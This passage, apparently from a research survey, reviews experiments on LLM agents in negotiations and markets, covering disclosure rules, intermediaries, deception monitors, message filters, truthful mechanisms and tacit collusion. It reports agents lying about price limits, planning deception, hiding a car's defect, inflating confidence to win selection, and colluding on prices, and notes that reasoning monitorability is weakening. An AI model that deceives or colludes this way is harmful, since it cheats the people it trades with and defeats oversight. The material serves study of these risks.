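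This objection doesn't affect their main findings about money, which rest on prices and completed deals and can be checked without reading any messages. The uninformed side took more of the surplus, training for profit moved prices by a third to a half of the surplus, and joint training destroyed some of it. The honesty scores and the counts of false bids, however, depend on a model's reading of the text. The figures for dishonest declarations don't, but they rest on the assumption that a broken declaration is a lie.

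Intention also matters less to the other side than it might seem. The buyer of the bread paid the same $2.30 whether the seller planned the claim or made it out of habit.

The reason an agent makes false statements matters for predicting whether a fine would stop them, since an agent that is only imitating human sellers might carry on. The agents' private notes give some evidence of the reason. In the bread sale, the seller planned a high opening offer and slow concessions in its published notes, but didn't mention lying about its limit.

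Ying and colleagues found more explicit plans to deceive. According to an analysis of the agents' written reflections, Gemini agents chose deception in 80% of turns after an unguided revision, and Qwen agents in 60%. When asked, the agents identified every false claim the auditor had found, so they weren't simply confused about the facts. After a revision that encouraged deception, Gemini missed about a third of its own false claims and Qwen missed 30%. But the same models wrote the reflections and answers, so this evidence can't settle whether the false claims were intentional.

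None of these four experiments fined agents for false statements. The sustainability game came closest, because in some runs agents could see how often each neighbor had kept its word. Bhandary and colleagues found that broken promises of peace, already rare, were even rarer in those runs, but the overall rate of dishonest declarations hardly changed.

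## Controlling what agents know and checking what they say

A market operator can try to curb greedy or misleading bargaining without changing anyone's payoffs, by controlling how much information each agent gets about the others or by checking the messages they exchange. Choosing what to reveal is hard because agents with more information about each other often trade less.

### How knowing the limits can stop a trade

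In a double auction, buyers and sellers all submit prices, and a fixed rule determines who trades. Stock exchanges use versions of it. Suppose two buyers and two sellers each want to trade one bag of rice. They submit their prices at the same time, without talking. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the other bid with the other asking price. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

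| Agent | True limit | Price submitted when only rankings are known | Price submitted when exact limits are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | $2.00 | $1.85 | $1.50 |
| Buyer B | $1.80 | $1.65 | $1.35 |
| Seller C | $1.00 | $1.15 | $1.40 |
| Seller D | $1.20 | $1.35 | $1.60 |

Agents that know only who ranks above whom on each side stay within 15 cents of their own limits because they fear missing a trade. Both pairs trade at $1.50, and the total gain is $1.60. Agents that know the exact limits hold out for more. Buyer B bids $1.35 because either seller could still profit at that price, and Seller D asks $1.60 because either buyer could still afford it. Both are right, but B's bid is below D's ask, so only A and C trade, and the total gain falls to $1.00, or 62.5% of the maximum.

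The exact limits don't determine which price the agents should choose. If all four submitted the same price, anywhere from $1.20 to $1.80, both pairs would trade and this would be a Nash equilibrium. But sellers prefer the top of the range and buyers the bottom, and they have no way to settle on one price in a single silent round.

In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues ran auctions like this with three buyers and three sellers. They tested ten models from 2025 and 2026, some already superseded, and used the same model for all six agents in an auction. Each model played 30 markets under three conditions. In the first, agents knew only their own limit; in the second, they also knew the rankings on each side; and in the third, they also knew everyone's exact limit. The table shows the gains five of the models realized, as a percentage of the maximum.

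| Model | Rankings known | Exact limits known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

Exact limits lowered the gains for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers. If every worthwhile pair had traded, each model would have realized over 99% of the maximum. The losses came from pairs whose prices didn't meet, as with B and D. These losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, so both sides had a lot to claim. Where that surplus was small, several models completed more trades with exact limits than with rankings.

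Exact limits also did harm when Erdogan and colleagues ran buyers on one model and sellers on another. All six combinations they tried did worse with exact limits, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The study's margins of error account for differences between markets, but not for how much a model's prices vary when it plays the same market again. A drop as small as Claude Sonnet 5's could therefore be chance, but a 30-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

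### When exact information helps

More information can help agents that first have to find a good trade. In another of the team's games, two agents swapped goods they valued differently. Suppose agent A has three units of X and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has three units of Y and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Swapping all three units gains A 30 points and B 270. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would even give up three Y for one X. That trade gains A 120 points and B only 80, so the total falls from 300 to 200. If A knew only that B prefers X, it couldn't tell whether B would accept that trade.

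Exact values made GPT-6 Sol more likely to demand such trades, and its total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. But they raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. These two models had missed good trades when given only the rankings, so the extra information could help them more. When the number of goods rose from two to ten, exact values helped nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's gains about the same. The larger markets also differed in which trades were profitable, so the number of goods may not fully explain the change.

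When agents bargained over a single item, knowing both sides' exact price limits could lead to more deals but less even ones. With four messages allowed, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew both limits. But among completed deals, the average evenness score, where 1 is an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A deal scoring 0.84 would split the surplus about 70 to 30, and one scoring 0.24 would split it about 94 to 6.

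Most of the surplus went to whichever agent made the first offer. Theory predicts nearly the same result when there is time for only one offer, since the other side must take it or get nothing. With six messages, exact limits improved the overall result for seven of the ten models, because agents had time to push back.

In earlier experiments, where both sides submitted prices at the same time, an agent that alone knew both sides' limits often got the smaller share. When Erdogan and colleagues instead let the seller make a single offer, knowing both limits raised the seller's gain with all ten models. An operator choosing a disclosure rule therefore also has to consider who makes offers and how many.

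### An intermediary that keeps secrets

An operator can also give the exact values to a neutral party instead of to the negotiators. Erdogan and colleagues tried this in 30 of their two-good markets with four models. A third copy of the model proposed one trade to maximize the total gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. The mediator got close to the maximum when it had exact values, but the agents did better by talking to each other when it had only rankings or less. The mediator had a different goal and prompt from the negotiators as well as different information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the values secret.

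The best evidence on confidential intermediaries comes from negotiations between people. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of participants negotiate the sale of a web domain by text, and 161 pairs reached an agreement. For about half of those pairs, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It used both interviews to write a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

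Negotiators can share private information more safely after they reach a deal. A buyer with a product launch coming up will hide the deadline while the price is undecided, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Either side can keep the original deal if a new proposal would leave it worse off.

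Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, and most changes were to terms such as payment timing, domain transfer and who paid the fees. People with the intermediary rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. The comparison group wasn't interviewed or told in advance that the system looked for "win-win" improvements, which could explain some of the difference. Yang and Nyarko also didn't measure what the added terms were worth.

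These results are about people, not agents. People in a short online chat often forget to discuss anything but price, and only 16% of these pairs had included any other term before the model intervened. An agent could avoid this by following a checklist of terms. The advantage of disclosing after the price is fixed should apply to agents too, but the study doesn't test it.

### Warning a buyer about a hidden defect

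Keeping limits secret also lets agents lie about them. In one of the bargaining runs by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In a private note, the seller had just calculated that 25 would earn it 2.6. The buyer inferred that the cost was probably above 25 and offered at most 26, which the seller refused, so both got nothing.

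*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could catch this sort of deception in a used-car sale. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would soon need a repair of about $6,000, and was prompted to hide this. The buyer knew only the mileage, the $12,600 asking price and a standard valuation of $10,990 to $12,540. The monitor, a small Qwen model, read the seller's reasoning and messages and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. Buyers and sellers ran on Qwen models of three sizes or on Kimi K2.6. Newer models have since replaced all of those used in the study.

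The team ran 100 negotiations per condition and checked 20 of the monitor's warnings by hand for each of the three seller models.

| Buyer | Seller | Warnings in 100 negotiations | Correct among the checked warnings for that seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 2B | 179 | 65% |
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 235B | 108 | 90% |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 235B | 103 | 90% |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 235B | 83 | 90% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% |

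Overall, 50 of the 60 checked warnings were correct. False alarms explain much of why the smallest seller looks by far the least honest. If the checked samples are typical, the monitor made about 116 correct warnings about that seller and 75 to 97 in the other conditions. Twenty warnings per model is a small sample, and nobody measured how much deception the monitor missed.

The warnings made buyers more willing to walk away. When a Qwen 27B buyer faced a Qwen 235B seller, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from about 8% to 41%. Completed deals also tended to have lower prices, although the average may have fallen partly because buyers rejected the most expensive offers.

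Subtracting the repair cost from the standard valuation makes the car worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500, but many monitored buyers still paid well above that. A warning doesn't include a better offer for a weak negotiator to make. The smallest buyer model walked away from the largest seller model less than half the time.

In one condition, Coffey and colleagues told the seller about the monitor. The number of deals fell from 59 to 44, but warnings rose from 103 to 109, so knowing about the monitor didn't make the seller more open. The only penalty for being caught was a wary buyer, which makes this a weaker deterrent than monitoring backed by fines. The seller was also told to conceal the fault, so these counts don't show how often a seller would hide one without being told to.

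### Blocking misleading campaigns

A platform can also block a message before anyone reads it. De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on a network of 30 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, a superseded Meta model. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors for 50 rounds. Every five rounds, a coordinator sent six of them a message urging cooperation, chosen from a handful of campaigns, some of them manipulative. A filter rejected any campaign that used fear, made exaggerated or misleading claims, or was too intense.

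The team rated each condition with a single score:

score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness

Cooperation is the share of agents that cooperate. Autonomy falls when messages change agents' willingness to cooperate, in either direction. Integrity is 1 for factual claims, 0.2 for exaggerated ones and 0 for misleading ones. Fairness is 1 minus the gap in cooperation between well-connected and poorly connected agents. With the average values from the final 20 rounds, the scores come to

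With the filter: 0.300 × 0.728 × 1 × 0.823 ≈ 0.18

Without it: 0.277 × 0.856 × 0 × 0.848 = 0

(The paper reports 0.176 for the filter because it averages the score over rounds.)

The filter's whole advantage comes from the integrity part of the score. Cooperation was almost the same with and without the filter, and when the team dropped integrity from the score across five runs, the unfiltered condition came out slightly ahead. De Curtò and colleagues acknowledge that treating honesty as essential is a value judgment. The judgment is reasonable, but it means the score mostly reflects whether the filter blocked misleading campaigns. A run with 100 agents gave nearly the same result.

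Agents without the filter had higher autonomy, 0.856 against 0.728, which the paper calls an "autonomy paradox". They were the same kind of agents and differed only in the messages they received. The formula is

autonomy = 1 − 0.35 × (share persuaded) − 0.15 × (share put off)

The messages put off 43% of their targets without the filter and 32% with it. The formula implies that they persuaded about 23% without the filter and 64% with it. The agents did resist manipulative campaigns more, but under the formula, being persuaded by an accurate message also counts as a loss of autonomy. The labels may also have contributed, since filtered messages were marked "Community-approved" and the most manipulative ones "URGENT WARNING".

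The paper concludes that agents' own resistance can't replace a filter. This follows from how the score is defined, because one misleading message sets the score to zero even if every agent ignores the message. Filtering was also easy in this experiment, because every campaign came with a field stating whether its claims were factual, exaggerated or misleading, and the filter only had to read that field.

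### What the remedies depend on

Disclosure rules and intermediaries depend on someone both sides trust with their limits. In these auctions and trades, the researchers supplied the true values. A real platform would have to get them from the agents, which may have reason to misstate them. The platform's own interests may also conflict with those of its users. Yang and Nyarko say legal scholars disagree about whether a company can be loyal to its users while also serving its shareholders, but they think this doubt is weaker for an intermediary that serves two people in one sale and doesn't make money from their information.

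A monitor needs access to messages, and the one in the car sale also read the seller's private reasoning. A marketplace could require every agent it hosts to share both, but a firm negotiating directly with another has little reason to share its agent's reasoning. Such access may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening in frontier models.

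Checking a claim also requires facts to compare it with. A platform can use an inspection report to refute "the car runs perfectly", but it can't catch a lie like the bread seller's without access to the agents' limits. Software on the seller's side can still check that the seller's agent keeps each offer within its limit.

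## Mechanisms that make honest reports pay

A platform that can't check an agent's limit can sometimes choose a rule under which lying about that limit earns nothing. The best-known example is the second-price auction. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three agents value an item at $40, $65 and $90 and bid exactly those amounts in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The third agent wins, pays $65 and gains $25. If it bid $70, it would still pay $65. If it bid $60, it would lose the item and the $25 gain. The second agent could win by bidding $95, but it would then pay $90 for something it values at $65. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so it does best by bidding the most it would be willing to pay.

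In this auction, honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. Economists also use "incentive-compatible" in a weaker sense, for rules that make honesty each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest too. The midpoint rule from the rice example meets neither definition.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally doubted that any rule could do the same for shared goods, since people would understate what the good was worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found such a rule. Suppose three firms' agents are deciding whether to buy a shared $100 data feed that is worth $50, $40 and $30 to them. They buy it if their reported values add up to more than $100. Each agent then pays $100 minus the total of the other two reports, or $30, $20 and $10. As in the auction, an agent's report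 doesn't affect its own price, so nobody gains by lying. But the payments total only $60, so somebody else has to cover the other $40.

### Two limits on what rules can do

Many group decisions have no such rule. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved in the 1970s that if a rule can select any of three or more options, and agents may rank the options in any order, some agent will sometimes gain by misreporting. The only exception is a dictatorship, in which one particular agent always gets its favorite.

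Suppose five agents vote on a supplier. Two vote for A and two for B, and ties go to A. The fifth agent likes C best, then B, then A. If it votes honestly for C, A wins the tie, so it does better by pretending that B is its first choice. Another voting rule might remove this opportunity to gain by lying, but it would create one in another situation.

The theorem doesn't apply to auctions because bidders' preferences are much narrower. Each bidder cares only about whether it gets the item and what it pays, and would always rather pay less.

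The second limitation concerns a sale between one buyer and one seller. Suppose a platform copied the auction and let neither side's report affect its own price. The buyer would pay the seller's limit, and the seller would receive the buyer's limit. Both sides would be honest and every worthwhile trade would happen, but the platform would lose an amount equal to the whole surplus on each trade. If the seller's limit were $1.00 and the buyer's were $2.00, the buyer would pay $1.00, the seller would receive $2.00 and the platform would lose $1.00.

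Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible price limits overlap, no voluntary trading rule can bring about every worthwhile trade without outside money.

When sellers' and buyers' possible limits don't overlap, a posted price can remove any reason to lie. Suppose sellers' limits for a bag of rice lie between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers' limits between $2.10 and $3.00. The platform can post a price of $2.10 and ask each side only whether it accepts. That price is within every seller's and buyer's limit, so the trade always happens and neither side gains by lying. A seller with a limit of $1.20 gains 90 cents while a buyer with a limit of $2.20 gains 10, but if all limits in each range are equally likely, both sides gain 45 cents on average.

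Now suppose that both limits can be anything from $0 to $1, with every value equally likely. No posted price suits every pair that should trade. Under the midpoint rule, both sides exaggerate. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, the prices are

seller's price = ⅔ × seller's limit + 25 cents

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's limit + 8⅓ cents

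A seller with a limit of 30 cents asks for 45. A buyer with a limit of 60 cents offers about 48, and they trade at about 47. But a buyer with a limit of 50 cents offers only about 42, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have produced a surplus of 20 cents. Under the two formulas, a trade happens only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 25 cents.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in this case, no voluntary rule without outside money produces larger average gains than this one. The table compares this rule with a posted price of 50 cents and the subsidized rule.

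| Rule | Worthwhile trades that happen | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint rule, both sides exaggerating | 56% | 84% |
| Posted price of 50 cents | 50% | 75% |
| Each side gets the other's limit as its price | 100% | 100%, before the subsidy |

The midpoint rule misses 44% of the trades but only 16% of the gains, because the trades it misses are the least valuable ones. The subsidy would average about 17 cents per pair, as much as the average gain from trade per pair.

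The revelation principle, which Gibbard first formulated and Myerson and others extended, explains why a rule under which everyone lies does as well as any other. For any equilibrium of any rule, a platform can ask both sides for their true limits, work out what each would have claimed in that equilibrium, and carry out the resulting deal. Nobody gains by lying to the platform, because it already exaggerates on their behalf. The honest version of the midpoint rule would collect true limits and refuse any trade with a surplus below 25 cents. A platform can therefore get honest reports without changing the deals, but honest reports alone won't recover the lost trades.

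A platform can get around the second limit by bringing in more traders, since double auctions lose less efficiency as they grow, or by making participation compulsory. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a fully efficient rule whose payments balance, but some participants would rather stay out once they know their own values. A company could impose such a rule on its own purchasing agents, though an open marketplace could not.

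### Do agents bid honestly?

These results describe agents that work out which action benefits them most and then take it. Albayaydh and Zhao ran second-price auctions with the same three values as in the example above. Llama 4 Scout's winning bids were always exactly truthful, while Llama 3.1 8B's almost never were.

The smaller model's bidding errors cost it nothing in these auctions. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89, but any bid above 65 would have won at the same price against honest rivals. The item went to the right agent in all 60 auctions. Against a rival with a value of 85, however, a bid of 75 would have lost the auction and a gain of 5. A platform that measured only who got the item would not have detected the difference between the two models.

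Scout's perfect record also does not show that it would bid honestly in other auctions, because the model solved the same problem 30 times, with the winning bidder's value always set at 90. In an earlier run, Scout looked less truthful because the software read the first number in each answer as the bid instead of the last.

The way a platform presents a rule could make honesty easier. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) places three LLM bidders in sealed-bid second-price auctions and in ascending clock auctions, where the price rises in steps and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay in. The last bidder left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Both formats create the same incentives, but in the clock auction a bidder only has to compare the current price with its own value. Another version keeps the sealed bids and describes the payment as a "price to win" set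 by the other bidders.

### Structured messages and runtime checks

Albayaydh and Zhao also tried to improve ordinary bargaining by replacing free conversation with a structured protocol. Two agents had to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B between them. An agent could make an offer, accept one or leave, and each offer had to state the turn number and the proposed shares in fixed fields.

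In a third condition, software checked every message before the other agent saw it. It returned any message that broke a firm rule, such as an offer that gave away more than 100% of a good or referred to a deadline that had passed. If an offer was worse for the sender than its previous one, the software let it through with a warning. The table shows the average value of completed deals as a percentage of the maximum, with the standard deviation in brackets.

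| Model | Free conversation | Structured | Structured with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 (10.2) | 75.8 (15.2) | 78.2 (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 (9.3) | 83.5 (6.6) | 82.8 (5.8) |

With the structured protocol, every negotiation ended in a deal. Scout's deals improved by about 7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with roughly 30 negotiations per condition. The checks added little to the average for either model, but they made the smaller model's results much more consistent. Scout's results also varied less, but the drop is too small to support a conclusion.

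These checks make agents follow the protocol but don't reward honesty. An agent can send a valid offer together with a false claim about its limit, and Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their software can't detect this kind of manipulation.

Their attempt to extend the method to three agents failed. The agents had to divide five tasks, each knowing only its own costs, and all three had to agree on the same assignment within six rounds. They agreed in 1 of 24 trials, and that assignment achieved only 52% of the possible efficiency. The failure is weak evidence about structured protocols, because the prompts were the same in every condition, the team ran out of computing quota before testing the other two conditions, and nobody had saved the transcripts. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest accepting a majority vote in future, which might produce more agreements but would let two agents push the worst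 tasks onto the third.

### Rules for matching without money

Some markets can't use prices. Matching rules usually assign school places and hospital training posts using each applicant's ranking of the options. The applicant's private information is a ranking instead of a reservation price, and the applicant may gain by submitting a false one.

Suppose Ana prefers company X to Y, and Y to Z, and each has one job to fill. X prefers Ben to Ana, and Ben ranks X first. Y prefers Ana to Cal, but Cal ranks Y first. Under the Boston rule, named after the city's former school admissions system, companies consider the applicants who ranked them first before any others, and their acceptances are final. X therefore takes Ben and Y takes Cal, which leaves Ana with Z. If she had falsely ranked Y first, Y would have hired her.

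Deferred acceptance removes Ana's reason to lie. Companies hold applicants only provisionally, so when X rejects Ana, she can still apply to Y, which drops Cal for her. Applicants therefore lose nothing by applying to their favorite company first.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested both rules and three others in markets with five applicants and five places. The agents ran on one of two models that have since been superseded, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning turned off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew the rule and everyone's true preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model, set of preferences and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries), and counted a report as truthful only if the whole ranking matched the agent's true preferences.

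| Rule | How it works | Is honesty always best for applicants? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99% to 100% truthful |
| Deferred acceptance | Places stay provisional until the end | Yes | Nearly always truthful |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade the priority they hold at different places | Yes | Often misreported, especially with Gemini |
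| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Reruns deferred acceptance without applications that blocked others and gained nothing | No | Mostly truthful |
| Boston | Every acceptance is final | No | Misreported far more than under any other rule |

Under the Boston rule, agents that misreported their preferences tended to get a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often left the agent worse off, even in markets where a well-chosen lie could have helped. However, this comparison changes everyone's report at once, so an agent's gain could come from another agent's lie. A cleaner test would correct one agent's ranking and leave the others as they were.

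An applicant can never gain by lying under top trading cycles, yet Gemini agents were mostly only 70% to 90% truthful, less than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, where lying can help. GPT-5.2 agents were more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Honest rankings would have produced an efficient result for applicants every time, but in some of the job markets fewer than half the trials produced one. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the agents misunderstood the rule or reasoned too cleverly about it, but couldn't tell which.

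The agents were more truthful than people. In the two markets where the efficiency-adjusted rule can be manipulated, 95% of agents were honest under deferred acceptance and 87% under the adjusted rule. In an earlier experiment with people, which used the same instructions for these two rules, the rates were about 55% and 70%. Some of the agents' honesty may come from their training data, since some named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning although the prompts mentioned neither. A model trained on text about deferred acceptance may not do as well with a rule that nobody has written about.

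Free negotiation generally did worse than the formal rules. A match is stable if no applicant and company would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. When the software paired agents at random to talk, they reached a stable match in at most 60% of trials, while deferred acceptance did so in at least 86% in every setting. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better, and in a few settings they matched the formal rules.

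All of this concerns lying by applicants, and the companies' preferences were fixed in these tests. Alvin Roth proved that no rule can always give stable results and also make honesty the best choice for both sides, so if companies used agents too, some of them would have a reason to lie.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

An agent may also misreport its confidence. Suppose several agents each find a document for a user, and a platform shows the documents from the two agents that report the highest confidence. An agent that benefits from having its document shown has a reason to overstate its confidence.

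Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, designed Audited Pivot Scoring to remove that reason. This four-part rule awards points to agents and deducts points from them.

The first part cancels the benefit of being selected. If being shown is worth 1 point to an agent, the platform charges each selected agent 1 point.

The second part is a proper score, a reward that is highest on average when an agent states its real belief. The score is

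*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

where *r* is the confidence the agent reports and *y* is 1 if the document turns out to be relevant and 0 if not. An agent that believes there is a 60% chance of relevance expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.60. If it reports 0.80, it expects 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.72. The loss of 0.04 is the square of the exaggeration, and this holds for any belief. Exaggerating by *d* always costs *d*² on average.

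Such a score might seem to be enough, but it fails near the cutoff for selection. Let *b* be the benefit of being selected and η the weight that the platform gives the score. If an agent just misses selection and exaggerating by *d* would get it in, its expected gain from doing so is

*b* − η*d*²

An agent therefore gains by exaggerating whenever *b* is greater than η*d*². Suppose the benefit is 0.10, the weight is 1, and an agent with a belief of 0.60 needs to report 0.66 to be selected. The agent loses 0.0036 by exaggerating and gains 0.10. The platform would need a weight of about 28 to deter this agent, and a weight of 250 to deter one that needed to exaggerate by only 0.02. Whatever weight the platform chooses, some agent could be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating. Charging for the selection benefit solves this by setting *b* to zero.

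The third part, the pivot charge, charges each agent for the value the others lose when it is selected. Suppose the first place is worth 1 and the second 0.63, and agents A, B and C believe their documents have 80%, 60% and 50% chances of being relevant. If all three report honestly, A and B are selected. If C reports 65%, it takes second place from B. The platform credits C with the expected value of its own document in that place, 0.63 × 0.50 = 0.315, and charges it the expected value of B's document there, 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.378. C loses the difference, 0.063, and another 0.0225 on its score. Without the pivot charge and the matching credit, it would lose only the 0.0225.

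The last part is random audits, which save the platform from checking every document. After the reports are in, the platform checks each document with a fixed probability, including those it didn't select. It pays the score and the credit only for audited documents, and divides both by the audit probability so that the average payment is the same as if it had checked every document. If the probability is 30%, it multiplies these payments by about 3.3.

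### What the agents reported

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on 200 web searches with six agents, two each on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Qwen models are small, and newer ones have replaced them. The team recorded each agent's confidence before mentioning any reward, then asked for it again under different rules. In some conditions, the agents also saw a table of the expected payoff for every possible report. The table didn't mark the best report, and each agent still chose its own.

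| Rule | Payoff table | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | Average distance from earlier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | No | 0% | 0.185 |
| Selection benefit only | No | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Benefit plus score | No | 51.6% | 0.225 |
| Benefit plus score | Yes | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Score, with benefit canceled | Yes | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.8% | 0.014 |

The selection benefit alone raised stated confidence by 0.218 compared with asking again with no reward, and adding the score reduced the rise to 0.070. Asking again with no reward changed reports by 0.185 on average, so much of the distance in the first three rows is ordinary inconsistency.

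The comparison put the score at a disadvantage. In these searches, the selection benefit and the weight on the score were both 1, so an agent gained from exaggerating by any amount less than 1 if that got it selected, even if it was not near the cutoff. A larger weight on the score would probably have deterred more agents.

This also helps explain why more agents crossed the cutoff when they had the payoff table. When a rule rewards exaggeration, the table shows agents how much they can gain from it. The comparison is only suggestive because the prompts differed in other ways. Still, a platform should be careful about giving agents a way to calculate payoffs before it has corrected the incentives.

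Most of the improvement came from canceling the benefit. The simpler rule, which charges for the benefit and pays a score, goes back to a 2011 proposal by Craig Boutilier. In 92.5% of searches, it reproduced the selection implied by the agents' earlier confidence, compared with 85.5% for Audited Pivot Scoring, so the pivot charge made results worse on this measure.

The case for the pivot charge comes from simulations in which software, not a language model, chose each report. Both rules produced honest reports when the software calculated payoffs perfectly. After Zhou and colleagues added small random errors, the simpler rule selected the wrong agents in 18.6% of cases and Audited Pivot Scoring in 11.2%. The pivot charge roughly doubles what an agent loses, on average, by changing who gets selected, so a small miscalculation is less likely to change the outcome. The simpler rule needed about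 eight times the weight on its score to do as well, which would also make payments vary far more.

The team ran a similar simulation on 50 database faults, with six specialist agents competing for two places. When the reward was the benefit plus the score, the selected agents met the benchmark's standard for finding the cause in 62.7% of cases, compared with 90.7% under Audited Pivot Scoring. Software again chose the reports, so these figures show how the rule would work for agents that calculate perfectly.

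### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Both compensated rules require the platform to know what selection is worth to each agent. In the simulations, exaggeration returned near the cutoff when the platform's estimate was off by even 5% in either direction. With that error, Audited Pivot Scoring reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, and the simpler rule did so in about 15%. A platform can know the value of a credit it hands out itself, but it can't know that an agent's owner earns a commission whenever a user sees a certain product.

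The guarantee also assumes that agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payment, and that they consider only the current round. Rare audits make payments very uneven. When the platform checks 10% of documents, payments in the web searches vary 15 times as much as with full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds it checks none. Some language models' behavior in the climate game suggested that they avoid risk, and a risk-averse agent might distort its report slightly or prefer not to take part. An agent that expects to be selected more often after doing well has a further reason to exaggerate.

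A proper score also needs an outcome that somebody can verify, so it doesn't work well for reservation prices. Auctions and posted prices work better there because they don't require anyone to learn the true reservation price. When several agents have studied the same question, a platform can instead reward each one according to how its answer compares with the others'. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* that a platform can do this while it is still learning how reliable the agents are. But honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the other agents are honest too, and the proof again assumes that agents are risk-neutral and think one round at a time.

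The payoff table may be the largest gap between the theory and the experiments. Zhou and colleagues never tested the compensated rules on language models without the table. An agent with the table only has to find the largest number, yet 6% of choices under the simpler rule and 13% under Audited Pivot Scoring fell short of the best one. The table also depends on the agent's earlier confidence reflecting its real belief. Agents could inflate that confidence too if they learned that the platform would use it.

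None of these rules stops agents from coordinating their reports. In the auction with values of $40, $65 and $90, the winner pays $65 if everyone is honest. If the agent with the $65 value agrees to bid nothing, the price falls to $40, and that agent and the winner can share the $25 the seller loses.

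## Tacit collusion among agents in markets

The two bidders in that auction would need an agreement and a way to share the $25, but sellers that post competing prices every day may need neither. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high or divide a market without an explicit agreement. As a group, they manipulate the market by weakening the competition that would otherwise hold prices down, so customers pay more. This can work with real prices and without any agent misleading another, in which case a monitor that checks messages for false claims would not detect it.

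High prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers can also charge too much by misjudging demand or copying a round number. In the stricter economic sense, prices are collusive only if sellers follow a strategy of punishing rivals' price cuts, so that each seller can expect a cut to be unprofitable.

### What a price cut earns and what it costs

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products that each cost $1.00 to make. Most customers prefer the cheaper one, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. The table shows each firm's profit per round under the demand formula used in most of the pricing experiments below.

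| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |
| Both charge $1.66 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Both charge $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

A single owner of firms A and B would charge $1.92, the monopoly price. The competitive price is $1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A's best cut, to $1.66, earns it an extra 7.4 in profit while B still charges $1.92. If B then drops to $1.47 and A follows, each round of the price war costs A 11.5 compared with both firms staying at $1.92. One such round more than cancels the gain, and after three rounds A is 27 worse off than if it had never cut its price.

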